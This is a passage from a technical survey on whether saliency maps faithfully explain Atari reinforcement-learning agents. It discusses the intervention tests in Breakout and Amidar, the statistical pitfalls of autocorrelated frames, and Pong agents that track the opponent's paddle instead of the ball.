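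The scores suggest the same problem. Huber and colleagues divided the Q-values by the real frame's Q-value, so every Q-value curve ends at 1. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in such tests, an area of 3.08 means the partly restored frames had on average about three times the Q-value of the real frame. A map could then score highly by producing frames whose value the network grossly overestimates.

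Some networks can process an input with parts removed and nothing put in their place. *READ* (2026), which studies networks that process video as a sequence of patches, tests its maps once by replacing the removed patches with an average and once by leaving them out of the sequence. The standard Atari network can't leave pixels out because it needs a full frame of 84 by 84 pixels.

### Recent tests on other agents

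*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies similar tests to networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. Altering the stop that a gradient method rated most important changed the network's decision in about half of all steps. Three attribution methods did almost equally well on this test but disagreed about which kinds of feature mattered. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods across four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two maps can therefore both pass a deletion test and still suggest different explanations of the agent's behavior.

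The same paper repeats its deletion test on networks with random weights. For most designs, altering the top-rated stop changed a trained network's decision at least 3.5 times as often as a random network's. For one design the ratio was only about 1.7, so part of its apparent sensitivity came from the architecture rather than training. The deletion test alone would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to run both tests.

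Deletion and insertion tests on Atari frames have mostly measured the immediate output, but an agent acts over many steps. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tests robots controlled by networks that take in images and language. It removes the top-rated blocks of input, reruns the whole task from the same starting point, and measures the loss of success. Rankings based on complete runs did better on this test than rankings based on the immediate change in the robot's action. But when the robot received only the top-rated blocks, it recovered little of its success with any method. The best score was about 0.10, on a scale where deletion reached 0.81. An Atari version would be easy to run because an emulator can restart from a saved state, and it would measure the effect on play instead of the immediate change in the logits.

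All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows the correct map for a trained agent. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes checking attribution methods on the console itself. The console's workings are completely known, so a differentiable version could serve as a reference. But a method that succeeds on the console could still fail on an agent's network, which has a very different structure.

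### What a pass supports

A map that passes both a randomisation test and an insertion test probably depends on this particular network and highlights pixels that matter to the network's output. Passing both tests supports the claim of local sensitivity, at least for the type of perturbation tested, and rules out the possibility that the map only traces edges in the screen image.

Neither test can show what information the network takes from those pixels. For the Pong network described earlier, which adds 0.6 to the logit for "up" whenever it detects a small bright speck, the map is bright over the ball. Resetting the weights would destroy the speck filter, so the bright spot would disappear. Restoring the ball's pixels to a blank court would raise the logit for "up" by 0.6, as an insertion test requires. The map would therefore pass both tests, even though the network moves its paddle in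 the same way wherever the ball is.

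## Do explanations drawn from saliency hold when the game is changed?

Moving the ball would expose the speck-detecting Pong network, which passes both the randomisation and the insertion test. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, Atrey and colleagues used this approach to test three explanations like those in their survey of 46 claims. They changed the state of Breakout or Amidar, drew new saliency maps and checked whether the saliency behaved as each explanation implied.

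### Changing the state instead of the pixels

In their causal diagram of the chain from game state to behaviour, a drawing function $F$ turns the state $s$ into pixels, and the network $f$ turns the pixels into logits. A perturbation method adds an outside cause $M$ that acts on the pixels, so it compares

$$f(F(s)) \quad\text{with}\quad f(M(F(s)))$$

A game intervention changes the state to $s'$ instead:

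$$f(F(s)) \quad\text{with}\quad f(F(s'))$$

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change:

| Kind of intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Blurring the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring a Breakout board |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player to a new place |

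The same change can belong in different rows depending on the claim. For example, mirroring a Breakout board keeps "there is a gap in the wall" true but can make "there is a gap on the left" false.

A fat-hand intervention changes more than the variable it targets. Scheines's *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* describes two forms. In the milder form, the intervention also changes another cause of the outcome, as when making a Pong ball jump across the court also changes its apparent speed. Researchers can correct for this if they measure that other cause. In the second form, which Scheines calls fatal to causal inference, the intervention acts directly on the outcome. A blur comes close to this second form if the claim is about the ball's position, because the smudge itself may shift the logits.

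### Atari games that researchers can edit

The standard emulator runs the original games, whose memory is unlabelled. Foley, Tosch and colleagues therefore began rewriting Atari games from scratch (*ToyBox*, 2018). Their software, Toybox, came to include Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game, export its state, move a brick or an enemy, and resume play.

Toybox can't reproduce the original Atari games exactly because their source code isn't available. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) checked the copies by training thirty agents per game, ten with each of three algorithms. Scores and rankings were similar in the original and rewritten versions of Breakout and Amidar. Space Invaders was harder to compare because Toybox includes only the game's first level.

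Atrey and colleagues used agents with the standard convolutional network, trained with A2C for 40 million iterations at default settings. They made Jacobian, blur and object maps, and measured an object's saliency as the average within a box around it. They relied on their template's premise that saliency should follow a learned concept wherever it moves.

This premise may be false, because an agent could have learned about tunnels on only one side of the screen. Its saliency maps would then differ between the two sides even though its weights never changed.

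### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues first tested the explanation they had used to illustrate their template, that the agent aims at partly finished tunnels. In the original frame, the blur map was bright over a gap in the wall. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, and in another version mirrored the ball and paddle too. The bright area did not reappear over the mirrored gap with the same pattern and strength in either version.

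They also slid the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle moved to the far left, and saliency still depended on location. They concluded that location confounds the link between tunnels and saliency. The agent digs its tunnel in a particular place during play, so the brightness there may be due to the location as much as to the tunnel.

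The result counts against the idea that this agent has a general concept of a tunnel, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong. The standard network isn't built to treat left and right as equivalent, because the layer after the last filters has separate weights for each cell of the grid. A tunnel on the left therefore affects the output through different weights from a tunnel on the right. If training has mostly adjusted the weights for the right, a faithful map should be bright for a tunnel on the right and dim for one on the left.

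Direct tests of behaviour suggest that agents can be this lopsided. Foley and colleagues trained one PPO agent for 10 million steps and another for 50 million. For each brick, they removed every other brick in its column, so that hitting the remaining brick would open a tunnel. They gave each agent 30 attempts per brick, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and counted the steps it needed.

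An agent that aims at tunnels should finish any tunnel quickly, but the median time ranged from 17 steps to 400, depending on the brick. Whatever the board looked like, the less trained agent sent the ball mostly to the right side and the more trained agent mostly to the centre column. The more trained agent averaged 777 of a possible 864 points, so even a very strong player can lack a general tunnelling strategy.

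These were PPO agents. Atrey and colleagues studied an A2C agent and measured only its saliency map, not where it hit the ball, so we don't know whether it favoured one side. If it did, the map accurately reflected that preference by changing with the tunnel's position, and only the explanation people drew from the map was wrong. If the agent aimed equally well at tunnels everywhere, the map misrepresented it. Running the near-finished tunnel test on the same agent would distinguish these cases.

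### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the maps were bright over the player's character almost all the time, but they were often just as bright over the displayed score, which doesn't show a player where to go. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it might use the score as an index. Amidar is deterministic, so a given score tends to come up at the same point in a familiar route, and an agent could in principle learn to turn left at 150 points, for example.

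They tested the idea that the agent uses the score as a guide to traversing the board by changing the displayed number in four ways:

| Manipulation | What happened to the displayed score |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | Jumped to a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Stayed at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Decremented | Started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step |

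Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of a game. All four manipulations changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and they single out as harmful the two that made the displayed score jump around. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the untouched game. They concluded that saliency underdetermines behaviour, meaning that the same pattern of saliency is compatible with different behaviour.

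That conclusion is right, because a blur map shows how much an agent's output depends on the score display but not which score leads to which action. Suppose that with the score blanked out, an agent's logits for "up" and "down" are both 1. A score of 40 raises the logit for "up" to 2, while a score of 90 raises the logit for "down" to 2 instead. Half the squared change in the logits is 0.5 in both cases, so the map would be equally bright over the score. But the agent goes up with a probability of 73 per cent in the first case and down with the same probability in the second.

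Here the map highlighted a feature that most people would have dismissed, and changing that feature did harm the agent's play. But the map could not show which kinds of change would harm it most. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a similar limit for networks trained to predict the reward from Atari frames. Saliency predicted how sensitive such a network was to changes in the game, but not whether an agent trained on its predictions would still learn the right behaviour in the changed game.

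The experiment is weaker evidence of how the agent used the score. If the agent used the score as an index to a memorised route, freezing it should have done at least as much harm as making it jump, because a frozen score always corresponds to the same point in the route. The emphasis on the jumping scores fits better with a network that reacts badly to sudden changes on the display.

Amidar agents are fragile. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a DQN agent on slightly altered starting states of Amidar that it could never have met in training. In one case, starting with a single stretch of the board already filled in cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, even though it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. The agent often stood still after changes to the filled stretches or to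 its own starting position.

The altered games were still playable. New agents trained from scratch with some stretches filled in earned 77 per cent of the normal reward, and those trained with random starting places earned 90 per cent. The original agent therefore failed because the altered states were unfamiliar. Making it take 50 random actions at the start of each training game roughly doubled its reward in those states.

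In the score experiment, a drop in reward shows that the agent reacted to the altered display, not that it had been using the score to choose its route in ordinary play. A useful control would be to scramble an equally large part of the display that is dark on the saliency map. If reward fell by the same amount, the experiment would be no evidence that the map was right to highlight the score.

### The score correlations

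For each manipulation, Atrey and colleagues also calculated the correlation $r$ between the change in reward and the change in saliency from the untouched game. In the text, they say that the correlations for object maps range from 0.041 to 0.274 and are insignificant "for all but one intervention". But in their appendix, three of the four are significant, and only the one for the fixed score isn't.

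| Manipulation | Object map: $r$ (p-value) | Blur map: $r$ (p-value) | Jacobian map: $r$ (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0.274 (1 × 10⁻¹⁸) | −0.10 (0.002) | No figure |
| Random | 0.142 (7 × 10⁻⁶) | −0.02 (0.49) | 0.281 (1 × 10⁻¹⁹) |
| Fixed | 0.041 (0.20) | −0.02 (0.44) | 0.286 (3 × 10⁻²⁰) |
| Decremented | 0.119 (0.0002) | −0.09 (0.007) | 0.261 (5 × 10⁻¹⁷) |

The sentence may have "insignificant" where it should have "significant". The paper's main point, that the relationships are weak, still holds with that correction. The largest correlation is 0.286, and squaring it shows that a straight-line relationship with one quantity accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other.

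Even these weak correlations are hard to interpret because of how the experiment treated dead agents. When an agent died before step 1,000, the experiment kept its reward at the last value and counted its saliency as zero. From then on, its shortfall in reward grew as long as the unaltered game continued, and its shortfall in saliency equaled the agent's saliency in the unaltered game. The correlation therefore partly reflects when agents died. Comparing only the steps before death would avoid this.

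### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues noticed that enemies seemed brighter in their saliency maps when close to the player. The obvious explanation is that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids running into them.

To check whether the pattern was real, the researchers first recorded each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical) over 1,000 frames of one game. They then moved the salient enemies closer to the player or further away at each step. If the explanation is right, saliency should rise as distance falls, giving a negative correlation.

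| Enemy | Object map, observed | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, observed | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

They concluded that saliency and distance are not correlated for any of the three kinds of map. This is too strong for observed frames, where the object map has a clear negative correlation for enemy 4 and a weaker positive one for enemy 3. The correlation of −0.298 reported for enemy 2 is probably a misprint, because its stated p-value of 0.35 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.03 with 1,000 frames.

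The blur map is the more important exception. All five of its observed correlations are negative, as the explanation predicts, with p-values around 10⁻⁹ or smaller. The Jacobian map's observed correlations are also all negative, but weaker, from −0.055 to −0.145. The pattern the researchers thought they saw was therefore present, at least faintly, on two of the three kinds of map.

When Tosch and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency mostly disappeared. Only enemy 1 kept a negative correlation on the blur map with a p-value as low as 0.01, and with five enemies there is about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least one such result by luck. This would be expected if something else produced the observed correlation, as low air pressure both lowers the barometer and brings the storm. Time could be the cause, since Tosch and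 colleagues note that enemies start far from the player and close in as the game goes on. If the enemies' saliency also tended to rise during a game for some unrelated reason, it would correlate with distance even if distance had no effect on it.

The evidence from the moved enemies is weaker than it looks, though. The correlations and p-values imply about 400 measurements for enemy 1, which was salient more often, and only about 110 to 150 for each of the others. With 130 independent measurements, chance would often produce correlations as large as 0.17 in either direction, so the analysis could have missed a weak effect. For the Jacobian map, the appendix gives a slope, correlation and p-value of exactly zero for every enemy. A measured correlation of zero would have a p-value of 1, so the calculation probably failed, perhaps because the saliency never varied, and the zeros are not evidence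 that distance has no effect.

A linear correlation could also miss the relationship that matters, for example if an agent ignores enemies until they are a few steps away and then reacts strongly. Most of the 1,000 frames would then only add noise. The distance measure also ignores the maze, so an enemy in the next passage may be close on the screen but far away along the path.

As with the tunnel, the experiment measured the saliency map, not whether the agent avoided collisions, as claimed. Moving an enemy in Amidar can't easily test this behaviour, because enemies follow a fixed timetable by default. Tosch and colleagues explain that a displaced enemy jumps to its next scheduled position at the following step. The enemy is therefore out of place for only one frame, which is long enough to draw a map but doesn't give the agent time to run away.

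Tosch and colleagues therefore replaced the timetable with other rules. In one version enemies turned at random at each junction, and in another they chased the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player. An A2C agent coped surprisingly well at first, but only because it used up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies unharmed. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the timetable it had trained on. They concluded that such agents had memorised enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

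An agent like this can predict danger from the timetable, so it gains little from tracking its distance to an enemy. A map on which saliency doesn't depend on that distance would then be accurate, and people would have been wrong to expect otherwise.

### A thousand frames are not a thousand trials

Some p-values in these tables are surprisingly small for such weak correlations. The usual formula treats the 1,000 frames as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. But an enemy 40 pixels away in one frame will be about 40 pixels away in the next, and its saliency probably won't have changed much either. A series in which each value resembles the one before it is called autocorrelated.

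Two autocorrelated series can easily rise and fall together for a while by coincidence. Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, point out that one pair of such series amounts to a single trial, like one patient in a study of whether diabetes and vision loss are connected. They simulated pairs of unrelated populations and applied a common test that shuffles the order of the measurements. The test wrongly reported a relationship in 30 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the simulation, whereas a sound test should do so in 5 per cent.

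A standard approximation shows the size of the problem. If the correlation between successive values is $\rho_x$ in one series and $\rho_y$ in the other, and fades steadily over longer gaps, then $n$ frames are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}$$

independent measurements. Suppose both figures are 0.95. Then 1,000 frames are worth about 51. A correlation of −0.2 would have a p-value below one in a billion with 1,000 independent measurements, but about 0.16 with 51. A correlation of −0.32, the strongest in the enemy study, would still have a p-value of about 0.02. The true figures for Amidar could be higher or lower, so the published p-values don't settle whether the observed correlations are real.

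Better tests exist. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, slide one series along the other and count how often a wrong alignment gives at least as strong a correlation as the right one. To do this, they cut $r$ points from each end of the first series, which leaves room for $2r+1$ alignments. If $B$ of these, including the right one, give a correlation at least as strong as the right one, the test statistic is

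$$u = \frac{B}{r+1}$$

and a value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. With $r = 100$, the right alignment would have to be among the best 5 out of 201.

This test requires at least one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Accumulated reward isn't stationary, because it builds up during the game, and the distance to enemies that gradually close in may not be either. The simplest solution for Atari is to play more games. With twenty or more independent games, researchers can compare the correlation between distance and saliency in the same game with the correlation between distance in one game and saliency in another. If the second is just as strong, the correlation comes from something all the games share, such as the timing of the enemies' movements.

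This problem weakens the evidence from the significant correlations that Atrey and colleagues overlook in their text, which helps their conclusion. But it also means that their data can't establish that there was no relationship.

### Two games and one kind of agent

All three experiments used A2C agents with the same architecture. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary and say that they emphasise the method of testing explanations, not the explanations themselves. That is a fair defence of the method, but their results still describe particular agents, and agents that learn the same game can differ a lot. For example, the two PPO agents of Foley and colleagues favoured different tunnels, although they differed only in how long they had trained.

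The score experiment also summarises behaviour by reward, although the claim it tests is that the agent follows similar paths from game to game. Two agents can earn the same reward on different paths, and an agent can follow its usual path but die early because of a single wrong turn. Toybox gives access to the player's position at every step, so researchers could compare paths directly. Tosch and colleagues did something similar in Space Invaders. They removed some or all of the three shields and recorded where the agent's ship spent its time. The ship stayed in the same places whether or not there was a shield above it.

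Atrey and colleagues expect their approach to work for other games with visual input, and partly for agents with a memory layer. Repeated interventions are a problem for agents with memory because these agents can carry traces of one change into the next test. Researchers without an editable game can still do some of this work by carefully editing the picture, and could make every change to the Breakout wall that way.

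### What "exploratory, not explanatory" rests on

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool". The best argument for this is that different behaviour can go with the same map, as the score example shows, so a map alone can't establish an explanation such as "it aims at tunnels". This argument doesn't depend on their statistics, and it holds for other games and other networks.

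In each of the three experiments, the map could have accurately recorded a network that had learned something narrower or stranger than people assumed, so the results don't show that the maps are unfaithful. They also don't show that most published explanations are false, or how often such explanations fail, because Atrey and colleagues chose the three cases by watching games and noting behaviour that was atypical, interesting or popular. Their closing statement, that maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour, is justified as a warning against relying on a map alone.

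Saulières still refers readers to the critique by Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of how researchers use saliency maps in reinforcement learning. The critique's claim that the maps are good for exploration has had less scrutiny. For that, maps should identify important features more often than a sensible guess would, and Atrey and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

A study outside Atari shows how saliency maps can be used successfully for exploratory analysis. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the character runs to the right through a landscape, and tested them on 11 other levels. Blur maps were bright over the score and timer in the corner of the screen, and over clouds and other scenery. All of these change as the character advances, so an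 agent could use them to track its progress through a level it has memorised, but they help little on a new one.

Song and colleagues tested a hypothesis based on the saliency map, that agents were relying on the scoreboard. They trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the target reward on the training levels, so the scoreboard alone carried enough information. They then trained agents on the normal picture with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. On the unseen levels, the average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the standard network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one. Separate training runs typically differed by about 40. The gain of roughly a tenth is modest, and the agents could still exploit the scenery, but it came from a change to training that was based on the map.

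## Why did the maps mislead observers about Pong agents?

Nothing looked out of place on the saliency maps of Pong agents, unlike the Sonic map, where a bright scoreboard raised suspicion. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made maps of agents trained with PPO and DQN. The maps were bright over all three moving objects: the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle and the ball. A human player needs to see the ball to know where to go and the opponent to know where to aim, so the maps seemed to show an agent trying to send the ball past its opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the same agents could no longer return the ball.

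### An agent built from named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem through a different kind of agent, based on a concept-bottleneck network. Such a network first turns its input into quantities that people have names for, then decides from those quantities alone. Earlier versions mostly classified images. Delfosse and colleagues adapted the idea to games by adding relations between objects.

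In their agent, a program lists the objects on the screen with properties such as type, size, and current and previous position. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between them, such as vertical distance, and an action selector uses these numbers to choose a move. The researchers trained the selector as a small neural network with PPO, then converted it into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the same numbers. The object list came from the console's memory, so the agent never had to find the ball among the pixels.

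A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the game ends when one side reaches 21. The concept agent averaged 17.2, about the same as a pixel-based PPO agent at 16.4. The researchers could trace the questions that led to a particular move by the concept agent, which they couldn't do with the pixel-based agent. In the Pong frame they examined, the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed to largely ignore the ball.

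This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between them was 99.6 per cent. If someone predicts the ball's height from the paddle's with a straight line, the typical error is

$$\sigma_{\text{error}} = \sigma_{\text{ball}}\sqrt{1-r^2} = \sigma_{\text{ball}}\sqrt{1-0.996^2} \approx 0.09\,\sigma_{\text{ball}}$$

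If the ball's height is spread evenly over 156 pixels, the range of the agent's paddle, then $\sigma_{\text{ball}}$ is about 45 pixels and the error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent that centred it on this estimate would usually hit the ball. The correlation may be somewhat weaker in a skilled agent's games, because steep shots leave the opponent further behind.

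The opponent's paddle may even be easier to use than the ball. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers, which makes the paddle a more reliable cue. The paddle is also much taller than the ball in the shrunken picture that pixel-based agents receive.

### Hiding the opponent, then freezing it

Delfosse and colleagues tested their agents on two modified versions of Pong. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays. The pixel-based PPO agent and the concept agent fell to about the level of random play, and DQN agents had similar drops. In the other, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it.

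*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes how to freeze the opponent. The game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells. Overwriting one has no effect, because the game replaces the value at the next step, but overwriting the other holds the paddle in place. The program compares the ball's last two positions to determine its direction, and freezes the paddle only while the ball is heading for the agent.

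*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* gives scores for more agents, including C51, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of future reward. Each agent trained only on normal Pong, and the human players were novices who had practised it for 10 to 15 minutes. The table shows averages that leave out extreme results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

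| Player | Normal Pong | Opponent frozen after its return |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) |
| Human novices | −15.2 (−18 to −10) | −12.2 (−17 to −6) |
| Random moves | −20.6 (−21 to −20) | −20.6 (−21 to −20) |

A score of −15 means losing by 21 points to 6, which is bad but better than random play. The DQN and PPO agents may therefore have made some use of the ball, or they may have returned only the flat shots, which arrive at about the same height as the opponent's paddle.

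The modified game is not inherently harder. An opponent that stands still for part of each rally should be easier to beat, and the novices did no worse against it. The *HackAtari* experiments by Delfosse and colleagues test this more directly. The scores of PPO agents trained on normal Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent froze, but those trained on the frozen version from the start scored 18.1 on it. PPO can therefore learn to play this version well, but training on normal Pong did not teach the agents the necessary skill.

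### An agent that aims mostly at the opponent

A made-up agent shows how this can happen. Suppose it can see the height of the ball, $b$, and of the opponent's paddle, $o$, and moves the centre of its own paddle to

$$y = 0.2\,b + 0.8\,o$$

Moving the ball by 10 pixels shifts the agent's aim by 2 pixels, and moving the opponent by 10 shifts it by 8. As long as the opponent stays level with the ball, $y$ equals $b$, and the agent plays perfectly. It would play just as well with any other two weights that add up to 1. Training on the score in normal Pong therefore does little to make the agent rely on the ball rather than the opponent.

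When the opponent is not level with the ball, the agent misses the ball's height by

$$b - y = 0.8\,(b-o)$$

Its paddle extends 8 pixels on either side of the centre. If the ball is treated as a point, the agent can still return it when the opponent is up to 10 pixels away from the ball's height, which easily covers the usual delay. But if the opponent freezes at 80 and the ball arrives at 120, the agent aims at

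$$0.2 \times 120 + 0.8 \times 80 = 88$$

This is 32 pixels off, twice the full height of the paddle.

A blur map of this agent would be bright over both the ball and the opponent's paddle, but the brightness need not reflect their weights. Blurring the tiny ball might almost erase it and change the network's estimate of its vertical position by 40 pixels, while blurring part of the larger paddle might change the estimate of the paddle's position by only 10. The agent's aim would move by $0.2 \times 40 = 8$ pixels for the ball and $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ pixels for the paddle, so the two would look equally important even though the paddle's position has four times the weight.

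If the weights were swapped, the ball would be much brighter than the opponent, so someone comparing the two agents' maps might notice a difference. But someone with only one map can't tell whether an object is bright because the agent gives it a large weight or because blurring damages it badly.

### Was the map wrong, or the viewer?

Delfosse and colleagues write that their results call into question both the faithfulness of saliency maps and their granularity, meaning how much detail they give about an agent's reasons. The evidence is strong on granularity but weaker on faithfulness, because the maps marked the opponent's paddle and the agents did depend on it. Viewers assumed that the agents were looking for a gap to shoot at, when they were using the paddle to work out where the ball was.

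The maps would be unfaithful if they highlighted the ball even though the agents didn't use it. The decision tree suggests that the concept agent nearly ignored the ball, but that agent had different inputs and a different network from the pixel-based agents whose maps looked sensible. To find out whether a pixel-based agent uses the ball, researchers could hold the opponent's paddle at one height, vary the ball's height, and record whether the agent's moves change.

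Even if viewers are to blame for misreading the maps, the maps are still not very useful. Pong has only three moving objects, and almost any competent agent will be sensitive to all of them to some extent. If a map counts as correct whenever the objects it highlights have some influence on the agent, then a map that highlights everything that moves will be correct both for good agents and for agents that use the shortcut. Viewers could not have used such a map to tell that the shortcut agents would fail.

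### Are the agents just confused by unfamiliar frames?

The scores may instead have dropped because the agents fail on any frame that differs from those they trained on, whether or not they use the opponent to locate the ball. The results with a hidden opponent can't rule this out, because the agents had never played without a visible opponent.

Freezing the opponent is a better test because every object stays visible and looks normal, and the game draws each frame itself. But it still gives the agent some unfamiliar input. The opponent is rarely far from the ball's height in normal Pong, so a large gap between them is unusual. The four stacked frames also show the opponent standing still while the ball moves, which seldom happens in ordinary play.

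Agents that receive no picture provide some further evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* describes PPO agents whose only input is a list of object properties, such as position and size. They scored 21 on normal Pong and −21 when the opponent was frozen. Strange-looking pixels can't have caused this failure, although the combinations of positions were still new to the agents.

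The direction of an agent's errors would be more informative than its score. An agent that uses the opponent to locate the ball should place its paddle too close to the opponent's height, and the error should grow with the gap between the opponent and the ball. There is no reason to expect this from an agent that is merely confused. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) shows a frame with the opponent hidden in which a PPO agent moves down and misses the ball. One frame cannot establish a pattern, but researchers could record the paddle's position over thousands of frames with the opponent frozen at different heights.

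The two explanations are also partly compatible. If a network has learned to treat the opponent's height as the ball's height, it will fail on the unfamiliar frames where the two differ. So far, the shortcut is the more likely explanation for the DQN and PPO agents, given the large drops with a frozen opponent, the successful training on the frozen version and the decision tree. This evidence doesn't show how much weight each agent gives to the ball.

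### Why did IMPALA hold up?

IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the true loss could be anywhere from nothing to several points. It faced the same unusual combinations of ball and paddle positions as the other agents. Those combinations therefore do not defeat every pixel-based agent trained on normal Pong, and an agent can learn the game without relying on the shortcut. IMPALA's modest score in normal Pong does not explain its resistance, because C51 scored even lower there and its performance still collapsed.

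*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tentatively credits IMPALA's robustness across games to its correction for out-of-date policies, its many parallel actors and its smoother updates. The IMPALA agents also had a more complex network than the standard one. The main text says the PPO agents used the standard network, but the appendix describes an IMPALA-style design. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain the difference in robustness. The IMPALA agents also came ready-trained from a public collection and were tested with different software. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences made the IMPALA agents more robust.

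Comparing the maps of the IMPALA and DQN agents would be a good test of saliency maps. If the opponent were equally bright on both agents' maps, the maps would fail to show a large difference in how the agents depend on it. If the opponent were clearly dimmer on IMPALA's maps, comparing the agents might have revealed the shortcut even though a single map did not.

### Removing the shortcut

The concept agent was easy to repair. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it, so it could no longer use the opponent's position. It scored 17.5 on normal Pong, slightly more than before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. It didn't need to see the opponent because it learned to hit steep shots that are hard to return. This repair requires knowing which object is causing the problem, and it would hurt performance in a game where a good player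 needs to watch the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues also gave agents an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and found that these agents did not rely on the opponent. This is slightly surprising, because an agent that follows the opponent also stays close to the ball. The made-up agent suggests a reason. When the opponent lags 4 pixels behind the ball, the agent's aim is off by 3.2 pixels. The paddle still reaches the ball, so the error makes no difference when only hits and misses count. With the extra reward, the agent loses a little reward at every step until it gives more weight to the ball.

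The same reward could help pixel-based agents, since only the training program would need the ball's position. It also makes Pong easier to learn. An agent that moves at random takes about 2,230 steps to get its first reward, and with the extra reward a beginner hits a winning shot about every 820 steps.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* disputes that an agent needs named concepts to avoid the shortcut of relying on the opponent. Its masks remove only the background, so its convolutional agents still saw the opponent and could have relied on it. These agents scored 21 on normal Pong, 20 with the opponent frozen and 21 with it hidden. Agents that received the ordinary picture fell from 21 to about −4 with the opponent frozen.

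The result is less clear with other masks. Agents that saw each object as a plain white rectangle averaged about 11 with the opponent frozen (interval −2 to 20). In separate tests, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* also found a larger loss, from 18 to 12, for agents that saw the objects on a black background. A score of 12 is still far better than the ordinary PPO agent's −15.

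The proposed explanation is that networks rely on whichever useful feature is easiest to extract. Convolutional filters favour things that are close together, and the ball has to touch the agent's paddle, so removing the background may make the ball the easiest feature to use. The filters and the background removal would both have to matter, because convolutional agents that saw the background failed, and so did agents that had no filters and received a list of positions. The failure of the list-based agents also shows that named concepts don't prevent shortcuts. Named concepts helped in the original study because people could read the decision tree and find the shortcut there.

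### Learning what causes what

Dillies and colleagues instead try to work out the rules of the game itself. Their program, COMET, searches for formulas that link each object's position to the console's memory, then for formulas that describe how those memory values change from one step to the next. A language model labels the results, for example as the ball's vertical speed. They aim to build a causal world model, a description of what makes each object move, which an agent could use for planning.

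From about 8,000 steps of a person playing Pong, COMET correctly found the memory cells for the ball's speed, but it was misled by the same correlation as the agents. It inferred that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, because the two speeds nearly always match. In fact, the opponent moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. This rule is more complicated, and COMET's search favours simple formulas.

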